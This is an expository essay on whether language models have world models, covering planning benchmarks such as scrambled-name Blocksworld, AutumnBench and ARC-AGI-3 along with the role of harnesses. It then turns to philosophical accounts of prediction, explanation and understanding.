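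Running all three planners would also cost far less than running the language model. The planners use a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview cost $42 per 100 puzzles, whereas a classical planner solved each one in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. Kambhampati's advice to use a planner where one is available is therefore still sound, even though his claim about what language models can do no longer holds.

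### What scrambled names rule out

A model might see through the disguise. If it works out that a set of meaningless rules is really Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, it can use whatever it remembers about Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains:

| Domain | Did Gemini recognise it? | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names |
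|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 |

With the names scrambled, the model solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in the others. If its scores had depended on recognising the domain, they should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise. However, according to Bohnet and colleagues, Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the model may have recognised a domain without the summary showing it.

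The choice of substitute names also affects accuracy. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on Blocksworld puzzles with 15 sets of substitute names, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names suggested a different but coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. When the names were random strings, it recognised Blocksworld and solved the puzzles with about 2,000 reasoning tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Misleading words can therefore be harder than meaningless ones. However, o1-preview did worse with random strings, though that prompt also differed in format.

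Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a problem about detaching and attaching the nodes of a graph. Gemini 3 Pro solved 41 of 124 problems in this form and 43 when they were stated in terms of blocks. Together with the results on scrambled names, this is strong evidence that the best models can work from the rules themselves.

The result doesn't extend to every recent model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld puzzles unaided, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Across four *PlanBench* tests, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so the difference may come from how long each model reasoned before answering.

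### Are the plans as short as possible?

A valid plan can be wasteful. Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan in a special kind of Blocksworld. The model has to find certain goal blocks, buried in different towers, and stack them in a given order. If each goal block is in its own tower and the bottom one is already on the table once uncovered, the shortest plan has

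C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2 × (n − 1)

steps, where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b and n is the number of goal blocks. Removing a block takes two actions, as does adding a goal block to the new stack. In one of their puzzles, the model has to put b3 on b16, with seven blocks above b3 and three above b16. The shortest plan therefore has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps, and Gemini found one of that length.

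The abstract claims that language models track the optimal length "with near-perfect precision". The counts in the appendix are less flattering:

| Type of puzzle | Puzzles | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block, increasingly tall towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, taller towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| One goal block per tower, more and more towers | 43 | 14 | 9 |
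| Two goal blocks per tower, more and more towers | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the first two rows, every valid plan was as short as possible. In the third, Gemini solved only 21% of the puzzles optimally, and in the fourth only 10%. For one puzzle in the third row, it used 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both the third and fourth rows, but the appendix's counts give 33% and 36%. Overall, Gemini produced valid plans for 61 of the 174 puzzles, and 43 of those plans were the shortest possible. This is impressive because many of the puzzles are enormous, but the claim of near-perfect precision fits only some of the valid plans.

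Bohnet and colleagues also report that classical planners hit a "hard wall" on these puzzles, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues that allowed 30 minutes per task, LAMA solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks and found plans of up to 1,194 steps. Those puzzles were different, so we don't know how LAMA would have done on Bohnet and colleagues' puzzles with more time. The 60-second limit is also strange for a comparison with Gemini, which used about 47 reasoning tokens per step and would have to generate 470 tokens a second to plan 600 steps in that time.

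The puzzles are also easier for a solver that notices each tower can be handled separately. It can uncover the goal blocks one by one without comparing alternatives, whereas a general planner has to search. When two goal blocks were in the same tower and this method no longer gave the shortest plan, Gemini usually used more steps than necessary.

### Using a rule and having learned it

PDDL rules are a complete and exact transition function. Giving them to a language model is like handing the agent in the corridor its transition table and asking for a route to the charger. A valid plan shows that the model can use a transition function, but not that it had already learned one, because it could have looked up the effect of unstacking a block in the rules even if nothing in its training had mentioned blocks.

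Scrambling the names makes this clearer because it removes most of the help a model could get from what it already knows about blocks or lorries. A model that still plans well is good at using the rules in the prompt, so the better it does on this test, the less its score depends on earlier knowledge of the domain. The theorem about general agents doesn't settle the question either. If a system can achieve enough different goals, its choices must reflect the transition probabilities, but here they could reflect them because the prompt contains the rules.

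In the terms of Kambhampati and colleagues, the tests give a model planning knowledge and measure whether it can assemble that knowledge into a plan. GPT-5.4 solved only a third of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles by itself. It solved all of them when La Malfa and colleagues had it write the problem in PDDL, with other language-model agents correcting the PDDL and a classical planner finding the plan. GPT-5.4 could evidently represent the rules well enough for planning, but it often failed to plan with them.

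Learning rules from an explicit statement is much easier than inferring them from experience, though it is still learning in some sense, as when a person reads the rules of a new board game. Most environments come without such a statement. A model that plans a 200-step delivery route in PDDL may still fail to account for a road that floods in winter, because nobody wrote a rule about it.

### Does a simulation in text count as a world model?

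To use the rules, a solver has to know what is true after each action. The third and fourth columns of the plan for the four blocks record this, and a reasoning model can keep the same record in its reasoning tokens. Reasoning via Planning used a separate search program to call the language model for each prediction, whereas a reasoning model both searches and predicts in one long text.

Bohnet and colleagues distinguish this kind of simulation from scripting, in which a model writes out a fixed routine such as "unstack everything" without tracking its effects. They favour simulation, mainly because the number of reasoning tokens rises in proportion to the length of the shortest plan. That is weak evidence, because a model that wrote out a script and then checked the spelling of each line would need about the same number of tokens per step. Their published summary of Gemini's reasoning doesn't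 settle the question, because it lists the blocks above b3 and b16 and then the actions that remove them, but describes the state of the blocks only briefly along the way. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model is repeating a pattern.

A model's activations can provide evidence beyond the text it writes. Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded the activations of QwQ-32B whenever a disguised action appeared in its reasoning. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the activations for different words that stood for the same action became more alike, while those for different actions moved apart. The model seemed to be replacing the ordinary meaning of "attack" with its role in the puzzle.

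They then added the later patterns to the model's activations early in its reasoning about new puzzles. Accuracy rose, by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names, and patterns averaged over all the sets helped most. Adding random numbers to the early layers also helped, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings, but in later layers the real patterns did better. The average gains were small, and the experiment covers only one model and one type of puzzle. The results suggest that the model uses an internal representation of what each action does, but they don't show that this representation includes every precondition and effect.

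The model from which QwQ-32B was trained developed similar patterns when given QwQ-32B's reasoning. The difference was that it didn't usually generate as much relevant text itself.

A simulation in text can therefore count as a world model. If a system writes down a state, works out the next one from the rules and uses the result to choose an action, it has a representation of how actions lead from state to state. The definition doesn't require the representation to be in the network's weights or to last beyond one conversation. A classical planner that reads the rules from a PDDL file has a world model in the same sense, although it didn't discover those rules. A script doesn't qualify, even if it produces the same plan, because it doesn't predict what each action will do.

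### When the simulation breaks down

A model can keep a written record and still make mistakes in it. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a public argument about how to interpret such failures. They gave reasoning models and ordinary language models four puzzles with explicit rules, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a pile of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model failed completely on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for a puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues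 concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replies that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. According to the reply, some of the puzzles had no solution, and the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a simple rule gives every move, but n disks require at least 2^n − 1 moves. With 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, and the limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two tokens for each.

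The objection explains only the failures on the largest puzzles. With eight disks, the solution has 255 moves and the same limit allows about 250 tokens per move, so a model that fails there has made a mistake. Later results support parts of both positions. Newer models produce valid plans hundreds of steps long, so the puzzle size at which models failed in 2025 was not a permanent limit. But Gemini 3 Pro also failed on large enough puzzles, once giving a plan of 16 steps where 1,614 were needed.

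In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) examined what goes wrong first. They built three simulated environments, which involved moving objects between rooms, navigating through locked doors and using chains of software tools. At every step, one call to a language model chose an action based on a written description of the state, and another call updated the description. A simulator kept the true state, so Song and Cai could compare it with the description.

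As the number of things to track grew, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to zero over a narrow range. In some failed runs near that range, it was possible to identify both the step where the written state went badly wrong and the step of the first invalid action. The state went wrong first in 71% to 78% of these runs, typically by two steps. Both happened at the same step in another 22% to 26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%.

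This fits the idea that planning fails because the model loses track of the state, but the agent's design makes that result likely. The call that chooses actions relies on the written description, so an error in it will naturally lead to a bad action later. The 3% figure is more informative. It suggests that the model seldom chose an illegal action while its description was still mostly right.

The comparison with a phase transition, such as water boiling, is less convincing. Song and Cai chose the environment for their main experiment partly because success in it dropped sharply in a pilot test. They write that stronger models reach the boundary later, but in their results GPT-4o reached it at a state size of about 16 and the smaller GPT-4o mini at about 19. All the models they tested were small or old by the standards of 2026.

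An intervention would test the cause better. If a program corrected the written state after every step and the invalid actions stopped, losing track of the state would explain the failures. Beckmann and colleagues tried something similar with the Manhattan network. They reinforced the taxi's true position after every turn, which removed only some of the network's errors.

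## What happens when the rules are unfamiliar or change?

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, one of the best model-free reinforcement learners of the time, on the standard game and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. A3C then averaged 0.60 points when given just the image and 11.10 when also given labels for the objects in it. A system that learned rules of cause and effect averaged 41.42.

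Moving the paddle up a few pixels could make an agent miss the ball. Suppose the ball moves down one row and right one column at each step, and the paddle is in row 20. A ball in row 10 and column 5 will reach the paddle's row in column 15. An agent could learn to wait ten columns to the right of any such ball in row 10, without representing the paddle's height. This heuristic always works in the standard game. But if the paddle is in row 17, the ball arrives in column 12 while the agent waits in column 15. An agent that had learned how the ball moves and where it bounces would do just as well in the standard game, and could also work out the new column.

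In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives much the same explanation for A3C's failure, suggesting that it had learned patterns of pixels instead of the concepts of a paddle and a ball. She also writes that moving the paddle made its performance plummet, but Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so their table doesn't show whether its performance fell. The scores varied enormously from game to game.

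Raising the paddle puts the agent in an unfamiliar state, but the transition function stays the same. A change in the rules is harder to handle. If the ball began to pass through the paddle, an agent that knew the old rules couldn't use them to work out what to do next. But it would have made a clear prediction that turned out wrong, which would give it a reason to look for a new rule.

### Exploring first, answering questions later

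*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a test that covers both situations. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment for as long as it chooses, with no reward or goal, and can reset the environment. In the second phase, it gets a task in a version of the environment that the experimenters have altered or given a goal. The agent knows in advance what type of task to expect, but not the details.

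AutumnBench applies this test to 43 small grid worlds, which include board games, growing plants and a hunt for hidden treasure with an unreliable distance sensor. Each world has three tasks:

- **Masked-frame prediction:** the agent watches a sequence of events with part of the grid hidden, then chooses which of six pictures shows the hidden part at the end.
- **Change detection:** one rule changes while the agent is acting, and it has to identify the first step at which the change shows. It gets partial credit for a late answer.
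- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

People did far better than the models:

| | All tasks | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| People | 90.2% | – | – | – |

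Twenty people attempted each task, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score as the human figure, rather than the average. On a task scored only as right or wrong, this gives people full marks if about one in five succeeded, while each model had a single attempt. The gap between a model and a typical person is therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

Opus 4.6, which Warrier and colleagues tested later than the others, was much better than o3 at planning but no better at noticing that a rule had changed. However, some of the planning goals evidently don't require a world model, since an agent that acted at random reached the goals 39.9% of the time within 1,000 steps, more often than o3 did.

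The original five models explored differently from people. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people used, but for every model the two together made up less than 7%. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done. This is a good way to experiment, because repeating the same moves with one change lets you see what that change causes.

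Models were asked to keep notes. In one world, Claude Sonnet 4 pressed "right", saw a blue square move left, and wrote that the arrow keys worked in reverse. After more key presses, it decided that "left" moved the square right and the other three keys moved it left. But things in this world move by themselves, partly at random, so the keys may not have caused any of these movements. The model's notes from the exploration phase don't mention waiting to see what the square would do. In the test, the square moved without any key press, and the model started looking for a pattern in those movements too.

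Poor exploration only partly explains the low scores. Each world is a program with rules of the form "if this happens, do that", so Warrier and colleagues could count how many rules came into play while an agent explored. For Claude Sonnet 4, 82.5% of the rules did, compared with 92.5% for people, yet the model scored only about a quarter of the available points. Its score also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 6% to 26% across four prompts on a subset of 24 tasks.

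A low score doesn't prove that an agent's world model is wrong. Warrier and colleagues tested a simple program that had each world's exact rules, and it did worse than people on all three types of task. The program couldn't always use the rules to get the answer. For planning, it searched only ten steps ahead.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a larger test of the same ability. Its games give the player no instructions, and the prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game and should win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that knowing green means "go", for example, doesn't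 help.

The scoring compares the number of actions the agent takes to complete a level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores 1%. Beating people earns a little extra credit, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. One that finished all five but took twice as many actions as people would score 25%.

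Exploring also uses up actions, so an agent can't try everything. The designers also checked that random play would rarely complete a level. They included a game only if at least two of ten people finished it on their first attempt. The paper's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that most people score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

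When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on games the organisers keep private, according to the April revision of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%. Models with scores this low had hardly got past the first levels.

Inferring the rules may not have been the only difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) adapted the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games to games played with short strings of text. In these versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level and people needed 47. The model may therefore have had trouble with the pictures in the original games, although some of the puzzles are spatial and the text versions couldn't reproduce them exactly. *DiG-bench* also compares play with and without the rules. A model that plays well only when it has the rules has trouble finding them, not planning with them.

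On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games under the standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting under OpenAI's conditions, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Following one game

ARC Prize describes how Astra played tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, using a third set-up that let it write and run programs. Astra began with a program for finding routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the predictions with what happened in the game.

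This is a world model in the sense of a transition function, and Astra checked it against the evidence, which the models in AutumnBench often failed to do. But ARC Prize points out that the human testers had no computer to help them, so we can't directly compare Astra's play in this set-up with theirs.

### Who remembers the rules?

A harness is the program that connects a model to a game and controls what the model sees at each turn, including how much of the past. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the moves and the model's visible notes, but dropped the oldest of these once the record became too long. Unless a model had written down what a switch did, it might have to work that out again on the next turn.

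OpenAI's own settings keep the private reasoning and summarise the conversation when it gets long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The difference for Astra on the private games was even larger:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
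| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's low scores in the middle column can't mean that it was unable to infer the rules, since the same model inferred enough to finish almost every game when it had a better memory. The agent in the dark corridor needed its history to work out its position, and an agent that doesn't know the rules needs its history even more, because it has no other evidence of what they are.

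It is less clear what the better harness preserved. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one turn to the next. Oddly, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little under the standard harness. Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking in its visible notes when it had no private reasoning, and the harness kept those notes.

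How much credit the model deserves for the 99.9% depends on what the harness contributes. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built by hand after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0.0% on another. Much of the credit for the first result belongs to the researchers, whose strategy happened to suit that game. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no advice about the games, and the company also uses them in its ordinary products, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of the model and its memory together, though not of the model by itself.

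Astra's 99.9% also isn't comparable with scores from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from that harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement and can't be explained by OpenAI's memory settings.

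### Which rules did it find?

An agent probably couldn't finish nearly all of these games in fewer actions than people without learning what its actions do. Experience with similar games may have helped Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3, knew which number stood for which colour without being told, a sign that it had seen puzzles from previous versions of the benchmark. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, but a model that has practised on thousands of invented games might only need to play until it recognises which familiar rules apply.

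We can't tell from a high score which rules the agent has learned. Suppose a door opens whenever the player steps on a blue tile, and a red block always lies on the way to the tile. An agent that picks up the block each time might conclude that the door opens only for a player carrying it. This agent would finish every level in the fewest possible moves, even though its rule is wrong. We would discover the mistake only if the block were somewhere else in a later level.

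The scoring makes this problem worse because it rewards agents for leaving things untried. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with OpenAI's context management, used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. It therefore saw less of what each game could do, and its model could have been wrong about any rule that didn't affect its route without lowering its score. The model was excellent by the standard of value equivalence, but we can't tell from the score how well Astra would have done on AutumnBench's questions about the same games.

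Astra's notes offer some evidence about the rules themselves. In the game s5i5, it recorded where each control was and what it did, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. But ARC Prize chose these examples for their precision, and notes made for playing a game may leave out the model's assumptions.

A program is easier to check. The agent in *Schema* (2026) writes the rules it infers as code, which also predicts the results of actions the agent never took. The ARC-AGI-3 games are programs too, so their designers could run both programs from the same position and see where the results differ. In the door example, they would only have to send the player to the blue tile without the red block.

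## Is having a correct world model the same as understanding?

Suppose the designers of a game compare an agent's program with their own and find that every rule matches. The agent then has a correct world model, but whether it understands the game depends on what understanding requires. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the 1940s, whether a theory that lets us predict an event also explains it.

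### Predicting and explaining

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. On their account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. An astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the sun, moon and earth. She explains the eclipse if she does this afterward and predicts it if she does this beforehand.

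The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If its height is h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of its shadow is

s = h / tan θ.

If a pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30° above the horizon, we can calculate that the pole's shadow is 17.3 metres long, and the calculation explains why. We can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow and the angle. This second calculation is just as valid and uses the same law, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

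A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both. Forcing the needle down won't bring on a storm. Hempel later still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every prediction could serve as an explanation.

Stephen Toulmin used the history of astronomy to distinguish prediction from understanding in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). He thought Babylonian astronomers had foresight without understanding, because they forecast the moon's movements by doing arithmetic on long records, with no theory of what the moon was. The Ionian Greeks had theories about the heavenly bodies but could predict very little.

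He also argued that every science assumes some things happen naturally and need no explanation. Aristotle thought a cart that keeps rolling needs explaining, while Newton thought a cart that stops does. A transition table can predict what both carts will do, but it doesn't show which one needs explaining.

Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, if we heat a gas in a closed container, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Someone who understands the theory can see this without solving an equation. An oracle that always gave the right pressure wouldn't provide that ability. De Regt's test depends on a person's skills as well as the theory, so two agents could have the same transition function even though only one understands it.

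### Could understanding be nothing more than prediction?

The case that a correct world model amounts to understanding is stronger than Hempel's critics suggest, provided that the model's predictions cover interventions. On this view, understanding is the ability to predict reliably across enough new situations and interventions. A system predicts badly, and so lacks understanding, if it predicts a storm whenever someone forces down a barometer's needle, or predicts that a flagpole will grow when someone lengthens its shadow by sloping the ground.

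We also judge other people's understanding this way. A teacher can't look inside a pupil's head, so she sets new problems. If someone objects that understanding requires something else, such as knowing which step of a proof matters, the teacher can test that too. It is hard to say what a pupil who passed every such test would lack.

Ned Block replied in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) by describing a machine that could pass any one-hour Turing test using a list. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and outputs the next line. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

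Nobody could build it. If the judge has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the list needs at least

1,000^30 = 10^90

conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. For Block's purposes, it was enough that the machine is possible in principle, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. As an objection to the claim that understanding is nothing beyond the right answers, the example works. It has much less force against using tests as evidence, because a real system that passes a sufficiently varied test can't be doing so with a list.

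Real tests are often much less varied. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe how GPT-3 matched nine-year-olds on standard stories about false beliefs, then did much worse when another researcher made small changes to them. A model could pass the familiar stories by memorizing a short list of answers. Millière and Buckner conclude that we also need to study the mechanisms behind a model's answers. They add that failures can mislead us too, since fluent speakers still make mistakes when their memory or attention lapses.

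### The case for a compact causal model

Block's machine suggests that to understand, a system must have something much smaller than a list of its answers. The flagpole example suggests that the system must also represent what depends on what. Melanie Mitchell combines these ideas when she describes the mental models behind human understanding as compressed, causal models that we can run as simulations.

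James Woodward's account of causation, which Millière and Buckner adopt, makes the causal part precise. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. For example, shortening the pole changes the shadow, but moving the shadow doesn't change the pole.

Neel Nanda and others trained a small transformer that illustrates compression. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat it as a case of a network discovering a principle. The network learned addition on a circle with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. There are 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised the ones in its training data and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

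By then it was treating numbers as rotations. To add a and b, it combined their rotations using the standard formulas for the sines and cosines of sums, then gave each possible answer c a score that was, in essence,

score(c) = Σ cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 ),

where the sum runs over five values of k, each a circle with a different speed of rotation. The score is highest when c is the right answer. One circle alone isn't precise enough. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. With k = 40, for instance, the neighbour would score −0.61. Adding the circles together makes the right answer stand out.

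Unlike Block's machine, this network has a method that works for sums it has never seen. However, numbers don't cause their sum, so anyone who counts this as understanding has to replace "causal" with something broader, such as knowing what the answer depends on. There is also no sign that the network knows why its method works. Schoolchildren can use a formula correctly without knowing why it works, and many teachers would say that they don't yet understand it.

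### Dominoes that test for primes

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that understanding requires more than a world model, by which they mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They use three cases from philosophers and scientists in which a correct model seems to leave something out, and they deliberately leave understanding undefined. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

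The simplest example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which stand up again shortly after falling. Signals can therefore run along chains of dominoes, split, merge and loop. To find out whether 641 is prime, we set up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and knock over the first. The dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall if the network finds a divisor, and those in a "prime stretch" fall if it doesn't.

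When the number is 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch stay standing. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes never fell, and can explain that only by their neighbours not falling either. The informative explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi claim that no amount of tracking dominoes could reveal this.

But a world model doesn't have to track every domino. It could record only the number in the input stretch, the divisor under test and the result so far. Testing the nine primes up to 23 is enough to show that 641 is prime, because its square root is about 25.3. This is still a model of states and transitions, and it contains the reason the other model lacked. It also predicts that adding one domino to the input will make the divisor stretch fall, because 642 is even.

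Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply. They object that if a state can contain any abstraction, the claim that world models capture understanding can't be refuted. This is a good objection to the general claim, but it is weaker against the particular model of primes and divisors, which makes predictions about other numbers and could be wrong. Even so, we can't tell from either model which of the two to use. We would need the detailed one, for example, to find out why a domino with a broken spring didn't stand up again.

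### Zagier's one-sentence proof

Proofs are a harder case. Gupta and Pruthi treat a proof as a series of states, each reached from earlier ones by a rule of logic. They quote Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps come in that order, not only whether each one is correct.

The example is Don Zagier's proof, published in 1990 as a single sentence, that every prime p which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. It goes as follows:

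1. Take all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p. There are finitely many.
2. Change each triple by a rule f:
   - if x < y − z, it becomes (x + 2z, z, y − x − z);
   - if y − z < x < 2y, it becomes (2y − x, y, x − y + z);
   - if x > 2y, it becomes (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).
3. Applying f twice restores the original triple, so f sorts the triples into pairs, apart from any that it leaves unchanged. It leaves exactly one unchanged, (1, 1, (p − 1)/4), so the number of triples is odd.
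4. Swapping y and z also sorts the triples into pairs. Since the total is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. In that triple y = z, so p = x² + (2y)².

For p = 13 there are only three triples:

| Triple | After applying f | After swapping y and z |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3), unchanged | (1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1), unchanged |

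The last row gives 13 = 3² + 2².

A patient reader can check these steps but may not see why f was chosen. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad holds that someone who understands a proof can pick out its key steps, explain why they are natural and summarize the strategy. Gupta and Pruthi apply these criteria and argue that a model that only tracks the logical steps can do none of these things.

A richer model could do some of it by changing the assumptions and seeing what happens, much as an agent tries out actions. Suppose we replace 13 with 21, which also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 but isn't prime. There are now four triples, and f leaves two of them unchanged, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). The number of triples is even, so the argument fails, and 21 is not the sum of two squares. A model that could run such variations would have found a key step in the proof, which uses the fact that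 p is prime to show that f leaves only one triple unchanged.

Where f comes from is harder to explain. A drawing credited to the mathematician Alexander Spivak shows each triple as a square with sides of length x and four y-by-z rectangles around it, like the sails of a windmill. The rule f keeps the outline of the whole figure but changes the square in the middle. The drawing makes it easy to see why applying f twice restores the original triple.

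The drawing predicts nothing that the formulas don't, but it lets us see a consequence without calculating it, as de Regt's test requires. A defender of world models could say the drawing is just a better representation of the same rule. That may be right, but it means two correct models can differ in how well they help us understand something.

### Bohr's atom

In 1913, Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can orbit an atom's nucleus only at certain energy levels. Karl Popper argued that to understand this theory, we have to know what problem it solved. Atoms give off light in sharp lines of particular colours, and existing physics couldn't explain why. In Bohr's theory, an electron that drops to a lower level releases the difference in energy as light. In hydrogen, a drop from the third level to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts, which produces a red line at a wavelength of 656 nanometres.

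Gupta and Pruthi argue that a system could simulate electrons jumping between orbits without understanding why Bohr introduced those orbits. Including the emitted light in the model would solve part of this problem, because the model could then predict both the spectral lines and the continuous spectrum that would appear if electrons could have any energy.

Understanding Bohr's theory of the atom seems to require knowing some history, such as what physicists believed in 1912 and where their theories failed, but understanding atoms does not seem to require this. Physicists later replaced Bohr's orbits with quantum mechanics, so a student can understand his theory very well even though it is not a correct model of the atom.

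### Stating a definition and using it

Teachers often take a good definition as a sign that a pupil understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a good definition is also a good sign of understanding in language models.

They start from the observation that people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. To state this formally, let an interpretation f label every relevant text as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

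f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, f*. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

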